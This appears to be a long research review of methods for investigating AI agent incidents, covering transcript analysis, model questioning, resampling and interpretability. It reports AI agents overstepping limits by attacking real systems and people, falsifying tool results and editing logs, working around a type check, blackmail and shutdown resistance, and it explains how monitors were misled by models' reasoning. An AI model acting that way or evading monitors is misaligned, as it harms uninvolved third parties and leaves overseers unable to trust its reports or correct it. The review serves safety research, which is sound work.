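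OpenAI says the shared credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. The accounts of how the attack ended also match. Hugging Face reports cutting off the intruders on July 13, and METR's transcripts show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked.

Matching like this requires cooperation from the victim, who may have reasons not to share logs. Someone also has to notice that there is a victim. In the police-tip case, the website's records could show that a tip had come in, but connecting the tip to Claude depended on Anthropic's records and on Anthropic coming forward.

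### Altered records

Some of the agents falsified tool results, so their transcripts showed commands or outputs that differed from what actually happened. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases that METR knew of from other evidence.

All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated grader they believed existed, and METR saw no case where they described tampering as a way to deceive human investigators. But a false result can still mislead anyone who reads it.

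The agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. They edited some log files, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which OpenAI recorded by a different route. This is a good reason to keep logs where an agent can't reach them, but a secure log can still contain tool results that were false when they arrived. To detect a false result, an investigator needs a second record of what the computer did, such as a snapshot of its files or the logs of the service that received the command.

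METR found no successful deletion of earlier entries and thinks larger-scale tampering would have left traces of intermediate attempts, but it can't rule such tampering out. The copy of the message board is open to similar doubt, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that ran the board.

### An involved model as analyst

The 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

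Some of the problems were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. METR was more worried that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

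METR didn't notice any analysis agent lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. A model that tends to cooperate with other agents might also cooperate with the agents it investigates, and reading hundreds of transcripts full of cooperation could make this more likely.

Some findings are less vulnerable to this problem than others. When an analysis agent reports that a message appears at a certain point in a transcript, a person can check the transcript. OpenAI's 20 true timestamps also gave METR a check that didn't depend on the analysis agents. Findings that something is absent are much harder to check. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans, but an analysis agent sympathetic to them would report the same thing. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, which METR found only on its third visit.

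Using another developer's model would help, although it might have some of the same blind spots. Investigators could also plant a few transcripts with known deceptions among the real ones and count how many the analyst finds.

### What cannot be recovered

Some evidence disappears during the run. When an agent's container (the isolated computing environment it works in) reset, the recent part of its transcript was lost and its memory reverted to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Two messages in METR's final sample, both from the same agent, came from a period lost this way. In its later reasoning, that agent remarked on seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Other transcripts stopped early, and METR could tell only because those agents' messages kept appearing on the board for up to several hours afterwards.

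Investigators can't restore a live outside service to its state at the time of an incident. Hugging Face has replaced its credentials, for example, and PyPI has removed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. If a company saved every tool result, investigators can replay a run for as long as the model makes the same requests as the original agent. Once it makes a different request, nobody knows what the real service would have returned. When Anthropic reran several steps of its own incidents, it used a Claude model to simulate the tool results, and it acknowledges that these can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

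The original model may be unavailable too. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its sealed internal model after the attack, which preserved the weights as evidence but prevented METR from running the model.

Context compaction causes a less obvious loss. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a run grows too long, the software replaces the older text with a summary and the model continues from that. Mythos 5's run of nearly 1,900 actions went through this twice. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that possibility rose from almost none just before the second compaction to about 40% just after it.

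An investigator who reads that transcript from the beginning sees a lot of material that was no longer in the model's context by the end. To know what the model was working from when it took a given action, the investigator needs the exact summary it received. If the company didn't save that summary, asking the model to summarise the same material again will probably produce a different one.

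## What a model's own account is worth

A transcript records a model's actions and its explanations of them. The explanations are in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. Investigators can also get new explanations by cutting the transcript off at some point, adding a human message that asks about the situation, and having the model answer as if somebody had interrupted the run.

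The chain of thought can reveal a misunderstanding that no investigator would have thought to ask about. Investigators can also pause the run and ask about things the model never brought up. They can ask the same question hundreds of times from the same point without one answer affecting the next, which is impossible with a human witness. But the model answers by reading the transcript up to that point, not by recalling the run as a witness would, and it may make up an explanation on the spot. The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

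### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on July 30, 2026, and judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. In their reasoning, the models mostly described the real systems they found as parts of the exercise. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable because the prompts ruled out internet access.

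The July report did include some awkward details. After writing that a real upload would be "NOT okay", Mythos 5 had given poor reasons for deciding that the internet was simulated. One was that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. Another was that the system clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

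Anthropic withdrew its judgement on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It then attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

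The UK AI Security Institute had been more cautious about its own incident with Mythos 5, saying in August that it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### The evidence of bias

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated an output this way only three times, about 1% of its actions. For 72% of actions, it described the output as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

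So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but mostly didn't during the run. However, the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and mentioned realism only in passing. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which described the environment as a simulation. If the original model relied on that prompt, it had some reason to treat a realistic website as fake.

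The internal research model is a somewhat fairer comparison, because it spent part of its run deliberately testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time counted 66%. This gap is much smaller, but in the same direction.

Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the run went on. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers at paused points acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went live around action 1,400. By then the model had dealt with many real email providers and phone services, which should have made it less sure that everything was simulated.

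Anthropic then varied the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under the ordinary wording, and in 27% when told its reply would be a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans. That may be right, but a promise of privacy could also lead the model to think it should confess something, and a model that tends to follow hints would then confess more often.

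When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When reminded that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

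### Whether the model knew

Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief. A model with no fixed view might answer 5% to one question and 1% to the next without concealing anything. The 88% figure is also less incriminating than it looks, because an answer that gave a small chance of real harm could count as an acknowledgement.

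At least three explanations fit these results. Mythos 5 may have represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, which would make the attack misalignment. The task may have biased its reading of the evidence, so that it never represented them as real. Or it may have represented different things at different moments. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, though its internal activity showed weak signs of doubts it hadn't written down. Some of the bias may also have a fairly innocent source, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

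The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on settling this. A model that estimates a 5% chance that its target is a real company, and attacks anyway, has knowingly accepted that risk. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even though its plan had come to include looking for cryptocurrency, an unlikely part of a simulated exercise.

### Confessions

Confessions need as much caution as denials. In another of the July incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic paused the model at various points to question it, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the company's system. Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific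 grant. The model then conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The second question is a leading one. The concession shows that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission once somebody raised the matter, but not that it had done so before the attack. Its reasoning during the attack almost never addressed whether it had permission.

The internal research model gave similar answers. When asked whether it had been biased in treating signs of a simulation as decisive and explaining away signs of reality, it agreed at least partly every time, and fully in 60% of responses. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also admitted bias nearly every time when Anthropic had them continue Mythos 5's transcript, even though they hadn't done the reasoning in it. Mythos 5, which had, admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers. These rates may reflect how readily a model accepts criticism more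 than what it noticed at the time. A useful control would be to make the same accusation about a transcript with sound reasoning and see how many models still admit bias.

A model's statements about what it would do aren't a safe guide either. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

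### Answers and actions in a second incident

The UK institute's incident provides a separate check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

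Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared what the model said with what it did. They took a context-compaction summary of its run and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once it had about four clarifications. When allowed to continue, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16.

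Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. An investigator who reports such a gap should therefore quote the exact question and try several others.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Another argument, which was circular, was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of it.

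All of the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. The comparison with weaker models makes inability an unlikely explanation. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence, because the maintainer was real, and any model that concluded otherwise, for whatever reason, would have needed bad arguments. A better test would be a task that the model can complete only if the target is real. If the bad arguments then favoured the target being real, convenience would be the likely cause.

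A model's account can also affect what it does next. The original summary in this incident contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which Järviniemi and colleagues replaced with neutral ones for their experiments. Without that change, each continuation would have started from a record in which the model's guess looked like a fact.

### How faithful reasoning text is

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In one common test, a model answers a question, then gets the same question with a hint that points to a different answer. If it switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues tried this with six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models in their study disclosed using the hint in well under 20%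 of cases, and that reinforcement learning on outcomes increased disclosure only up to an early plateau.

This means that silence in a transcript is weak evidence. Suppose a model mentions a factor in 20% of the cases where it mattered and never mentions it otherwise. If the reasoning is silent about the factor, the odds that it mattered change by a factor of

P(silent | it mattered) / P(silent | it did not) = 0.8 / 1 = 0.8,

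so they fall by only a fifth. Silence was common in the UK institute's experiments too. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

Mythos 5's reasoning in the PyPI incident raises a different problem, because the reason it gave at length may not have been the real one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that found something similar on a small scale, in which models rationalised answers that a bias in the prompt had influenced, without acknowledging the bias. *Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test that suits such cases. The researcher changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. When Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos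 5, stronger signs that the internet was real made the model mention that possibility more often but barely changed what it did.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. So an investigator might reasonably trust some parts of a transcript more than others. Mythos 5 could hardly have kept track of email accounts, phone numbers and package versions over nearly 1,900 actions without writing its plans down, and those plans are probably a good guide to how it carried out the attack. It could have uploaded a file without writing that the internet was simulated, so that statement deserves less trust.

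### When training has rewarded the reasoning

Reasoning text becomes less informative if the developer's graders can see it during training. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, and the grader lowers its score because of the stated plan. The model can score better by not cheating, or by cheating without writing the plan down. Reinforcement learning may strengthen either habit, and if it strengthens the second, the model will still cheat but its reasoning text won't show the plan.

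Anthropic exposed its models to this risk by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post based on the company's own disclosures, reports that a technical error let the reward function see the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and was confined to office tasks, graphical interface tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much this had affected the final model's reasoning. A separate error had earlier exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training.

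Readers of the post disagreed about the damage. One argued that these tasks have checkable results, so the content of the reasoning should not have affected the grades. Another replied that a grader model reading the whole attempt would penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if it was only supposed to judge whether the task was complete. A third pointed to Opus 4.8, which had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, where 7.8% of episodes were affected. The two models' results on tests of stealth and of how easily monitors can follow their reasoning were not significantly different. This is mildly reassuring, although the models also differ in other ways.

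The post doesn't treat the accidents as the main problem. Its appendix offers a guess that Claude models put less of their reasoning into text than OpenAI's models do, mostly because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output. Training that polishes the output would then polish the thinking too. The post also warns that a later model can inherit the habit if its developer starts its training on an earlier model's reasoning. So even if graders never saw Mythos 5's reasoning, the training of earlier models could have affected it.

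An investigator therefore needs to know in which training episodes the grader could read the reasoning. The post suggests changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and checking whether the score changes. It also suggests inspecting what the grader receives in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or over 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%.

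### Why investigators still read it

Despite its reversal, Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no clear way to verify either source, but couldn't have understood their incident at all without the chain of thought.

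Anthropic's tests of one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, show that a model's written reasoning can either mislead a monitor or help it. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the PyPI incident, because it judged from the claims about a simulation that the activity was permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's incident, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. It caught that incident because the model had written about the harm.

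*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that reasoning should stay readable, because investigators need the text to work out which questions to ask. With Opus 4.5's invented search results, for instance, few people would have thought to ask about prompt injection. The essay therefore disagrees with a common view that developers can give up readable reasoning as long as a monitor can still predict the properties they care about, such as whether the model is cheating. It argues that even a perfect monitor for yes-or-no questions would not be enough.

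If reasoning becomes unreadable, investigators will need another source of hypotheses. Without readable reasoning in the PyPI incident, they would have seen the model's actions but not its remarks about a simulation, and might never have thought to test whether believing the internet was real would change the model's behavior.

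## Rerunning the incident with changed prompts

Anthropic's researchers cut off Mythos 5's transcript before the upload, edited the model's context, and had the model continue from there many times. Researchers call this resampling, and they call a change to one element of the context a counterfactual edit.

Unlike reading the chain of thought or questioning the model, rerunning the incident doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It also shows how typical the incident was. A transcript records only one of the many ways the model could have continued from the same point, and the others may have been much better or much worse.

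### The procedure

1. Restore the context. The model needs the exact text it was working from, the same version and settings, and the files as they stood at the time.
2. Choose a decision point. Anthropic used action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring the network, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. For very long transcripts, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search, in which investigators resample from different turns to find where the bad outcome became likely.
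3. Measure the baseline rate, which is how often the model takes the action when nothing has changed.
4. Change one element, such as a sentence in the prompt or a line in a tool's output.
5. Resample from the edited context, for the same number of turns as before.
6. Grade every run by the same criteria. With hundreds of runs, another model usually does this, and people check a sample.
7. Compare the two rates.

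If A is the action, C the original context and C′ the edited one, the effect of the edit is

Δ = P(A | C) − P(A | C′).

The weights are the same in both terms, so Δ measures how much one circumstance mattered to this particular model.

### How many runs it takes

Investigators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the significance level). For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is then roughly

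*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To detect a fall from 45% to 40%, an investigator needs 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 runs per condition. For a fall from 86% to 18%, the formula gives five. The formula is unreliable for samples that small, but a stricter exact test still needs only about ten.

Fifteen hundred single-turn runs are practical, but repeating a whole incident that many times is hardly feasible, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Investigators therefore mostly replay a few turns around a decision.

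Repeating runs from one decision point reveals little about other decision points. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5's answers after dangerous and harmless actions, it noted that extra samples from the same actions would add little precision because those samples were so highly correlated. Testing many prompt edits also raises the risk of a false positive. An investigator who tests 20 edits that have no effect, at 5% significance, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, so a surprising result needs to be confirmed with a fresh set of runs.

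### The Kimi K2 Thinking case

*Model Incrimination* applies this approach in its six environments, where models act as agents. The researchers read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. They have no known correct explanation of the model's behavior to check against, so they judge a hypothesis by whether independent experiments agree.

In the Kimi K2 Thinking case, which the warning-shot essay describes in simplified form, the model had to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming mistake, to a software library. It then had to commit a marker file, meaning save it to the project's history. The library already had many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix the errors first or violate its instructions by working around the check. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. In its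 reasoning, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers tested whether Kimi was avoiding work or wrongly thought it should leave the errors alone. If it was avoiding work, it should use fewer workarounds as the number of errors went down, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have said that the errors should be left alone when asked about another agent in the same situation, but it never did.

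Asking in the third person can greatly change a model's answer. In another environment, according to a reader's comment on *why did my model do that*, Kimi said that reading a secret file was legitimate 80% of the time when asked as part of its own run and 0% when asked in the third person.

The smooth fall is good evidence that the amount of work mattered, but it doesn't entirely distinguish unwillingness from inability, because a library with fewer errors is also easier to repair. To distinguish the two, an investigator could compare a library that has many trivial errors with one that has a few difficult ones.

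The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a broad review of its work and a narrow one that would miss the workaround. A model hiding something should pick the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, and Kimi didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

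The researchers also say they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test or found the choice confusing, or it may have known it was cheating and been unwilling to cover it up. Collecting enough examples is also difficult, because at a 13% rate it takes about 230 runs to get 30 workarounds to study. The essay generally advises updating very little on a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked. Here the researchers could have checked the test by telling Kimi to conceal a shortcut and seeing whether it then chose the narrow review.

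### Blackmail and shutdown

Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, the drop used in the sample-size example, after Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction. In another study the essay cites, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence against the idea that a wish to survive drove the blackmail, but it is weaker than it seems because a motive can affect the action without acting through those sentences.

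Thomson, who built a system of AI agents that design and run such experiments, tried removing different wording from the same test. One line in GPT-4.1's prompt described working independently from its user as a strength, and another instructed it not to wait for confirmation. Removing both lines also shortened the prompt, so the system planned a placebo condition that replaced them with neutral sentences of similar length. If the placebo changes the behaviour as much as the removal does, the content of the lines probably wasn't responsible.

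In an early round of this experiment, the result depended on the grader. By one automated grader's count, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 85% to 62.5%. By a second grader's count, the model used its compromising information in all 25 runs checked with the original prompt and in all 25 without the two lines. The model's method may have changed, since direct threats fell from 80% of those runs to 56%, but with 25 runs in each condition, that difference could still be chance. Thomson concludes overall that minor changes to the prompt push GPT-4.1 towards indirect methods, such as getting a trusted ally to make the threat, which the test's built-in graders don't count as blackmail. An investigator relying on those graders might conclude that an edit had made the model safer when it had only made the blackmail harder to detect.

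Thomson's system also included a warning that if the text an edit is supposed to replace differs from the real prompt by even one character, the software may change nothing and report no error. Both conditions are then identical, and the investigator reports that the sentence had no effect, though it was never changed.

The shutdown case is simpler, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda ended the resistance just by making the priorities clear. A strong drive for self-preservation should have persisted, because the threat to the model was unchanged. The result fits confusion much better, although it can't rule out a weak preference that any clear order would override.

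### Signs that Mythos 5 noticed and ignored

Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5 transcript had a different result. The researchers altered the tool outputs to look more like the live internet or more like a simulation, adding details such as genuine or fake certificate information. They then replayed five turns from each of the two decision points.

At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs when it saw signs of a real network, compared with about 11% when it didn't. It acted outside its sandbox in around 45% of runs with or without those signs. At action 58, it went outside the sandbox in about 74% to 89% of runs, whichever version it saw. In one run, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

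If Mythos 5 had been attacking only because it thought the internet was simulated, such a large shift in what it wrote should have changed its behavior. The unchanged 45% rate is therefore fairly strong evidence against the explanation Anthropic gave in July. But a model that goes from 1% to 10% confidence that its target is real may start writing that it "might be real" without becoming confident enough to stop. Also, by the calculation above, Anthropic would have needed about 1,500 runs per condition to detect a five-point effect, so the result rules out only a large effect.

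Mythos 5 did change its behavior when the researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service or a replica. With that line in place, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Tool output doesn't normally include such a statement, so the line may have worked partly as a hint about what somebody wanted the model to do.

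The researchers also tried inserting a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended heavily on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. It suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. The experiment had no placebo. The original runs contained no human messages after the start, so an unrelated message might also have interrupted the model. Comparing the effect of such a message with that of the reminder would show how much of the 90% came from the reminder's content.

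These figures also cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that a prompt specifying the permitted systems would probably have kept Mythos 5 off the internet. By action 67, such a prompt would have been dozens of turns old. But the model would have read it before forming any plan, whereas the reminder came when the model would have had to abandon a plan already in progress. Anthropic could settle this by rerunning the exercise from the beginning with the scope in the original prompt.

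### When the other two models stopped

After breaking into several third-party systems, the internal research model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

A low stopping rate at one moment doesn't show whether the model would eventually have stopped. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). But if the same considerations kept leading it to the same decision, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

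The researchers then tried several edits at the same point. In some, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling.

| Edit | Replays in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's identifying details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with neutral text | 14% |
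| Reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral text serves as a placebo. It seems to have raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so interfering with the model's reasoning may have some effect by itself. The last row should therefore be compared with 14%, which still leaves a difference of 86 points. Unlike Mythos 5, this model did act on the belief that its target was real once that belief was in its reasoning, but it rarely reached that belief by itself. When Anthropic replayed the earlier period in which the model had tested its surroundings, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

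The lack of a way to end the task also mattered. Another edit to the instructions let the model stop without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid justification. In replays from the point where its original target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Being allowed to stop when the target went down might have prevented the incident.

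Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, so Anthropic expected more evidence of this to have little effect. With a domain record showing a years-old business, the model touched the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those runs only read information. A more forceful note in the user's turn cut it to zero. The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. With samples of that size, the drop to 23% is far too large to be chance, but a real effect of the domain record of up to about 20 points in either direction could have gone undetected.

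Both models attacked real systems during a misconfigured exercise. In reruns with changed prompts, Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, while Mythos 5 mostly continued despite evidence that its target was real. Someone summarizing the incidents might have attributed both to the same confusion.

### What an edit can get wrong

In multi-turn replays, part of any difference may come from simulated tool results that imitate the internet unconvincingly. Starting partway through a transcript also distorts the results, because the model reads its own earlier misbehaviour and may continue it. Mythos 5's high rates at action 67 may be partly due to the 66 actions before it.

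In *why did my model do that*, the researchers attribute one case of deception to DeepSeek R1's extreme tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which they had written for it. Removing sentences about R1's identity from its reasoning reduced the deception from 46.9% to 33%, so those sentences contributed to the deception but don't explain most of it. The researchers didn't find this tendency in the other models they studied.

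Models can also detect that someone has altered their output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models low-stakes choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which each model had a stable preference. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as though the model had written it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9–35% of cases, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, often without saying that anything was wrong.

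An investigator who plants a thought in a model's reasoning may therefore see no effect because the model rejected the thought, and wrongly conclude that the thought doesn't matter. The problem may be worse with harmful transcripts. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of transcripts that showed it misbehaving, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of it misbehaving this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown turns it had really written. They also found that a software tool had added hidden formatting tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, and that Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as a clue. So even an unedited replay can differ from the original. Because their study covers text attributed to the model itself, it gives investigators a reason to edit tool outputs or user messages instead where possible, as Anthropic did with the certificates.

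A model that recognises a test may behave differently from the start. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 recognised a scenario and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But *why did my model do that* found that Kimi K2.5 behaved nearly identically in runs where it mentioned a possible test and runs where it didn't. That comparison can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

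The same study shows why changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If two reasons are each enough to produce an action, removing only one has no visible effect. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email for a company and discovered that the company's main client was using the product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this to investors. Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced the rate to zero. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, and it approached 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together. Changing Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own but noticeably lowered the rate once other motives were gone.

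The recipient also affected how often Kimi disclosed the problem, but not in the way its stated ethical concerns would suggest. Kimi disclosed it in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model. But changing the recipient also changes what a normal email would contain, and a landlord would not usually expect a report on a tenant's clients. The warning-shot essay warns about such side effects and about incomplete edits, which leave some of the supposed cause in place.

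### Why sensitivity to a prompt doesn't clear the model

A large Δ doesn't rule out a problem with the model. The standard prompt in the blackmail test contains the instruction that Hopman and colleagues removed, yet Opus 4.6 never blackmailed anyone in Thomson's runs. The instruction produced blackmail only in combination with something about the earlier model. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on these tests since the original study, which suggests that training can remove the problem even if the prompt stays the same. However, newer models may have learned to recognise a famous test, so the comparison isn't perfect.

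The kind of edit that stopped the behaviour also matters. If a model stops when it learns a fact it had no way of knowing, such as that a file belongs to a customer, a mistake is a reasonable explanation. If it stops only when directly prohibited, the edit shows that it can follow an order. A decent employee doesn't need to be told which companies not to break into, and an agent's operator can't foresee every prohibition it might need. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its target was real but still needed an outright statement, so its obedience to that statement is only modestly reassuring.

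A deliberately misaligned model might also pass the clarification test. The warning-shot essay predicts that a competent one would misbehave mainly where it had plausible deniability, which ambiguous instructions provide. Clarifying the instructions removes that excuse, so a calculating model would behave better afterward, as a confused one would. The improvement is therefore very weak evidence for either explanation.

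To tell a confused model from a calculating one, an investigator needs a prompt edit that would affect them differently. One option is to leave the instructions ambiguous and change only how likely the model is to get caught. Only a calculating model has a reason to respond to that change, and it should misbehave more when nobody is checking.

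## Looking inside the weights

A confused model and a calculating one may compute their replies differently even when they respond identically to a prompt edit. An investigator who can only send queries cannot observe that computation.

An investigator who has a model's weights can observe its internal computation. As the model reads a transcript, it passes each token through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for that token, called an activation. The investigator can record these activations, test what they represent, and alter them partway through to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Recording activations is simpler than rerunning an incident because it requires no random sampling or simulated tools. Feeding the saved transcript through the same weights reproduces the original activations almost exactly.

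Activations are no easier to read than the weights, so researchers have built tools to interpret them. Few outsiders can get a closed model's weights, and most of this research comes from developers or uses open-weight models.

### Probes, features and steering

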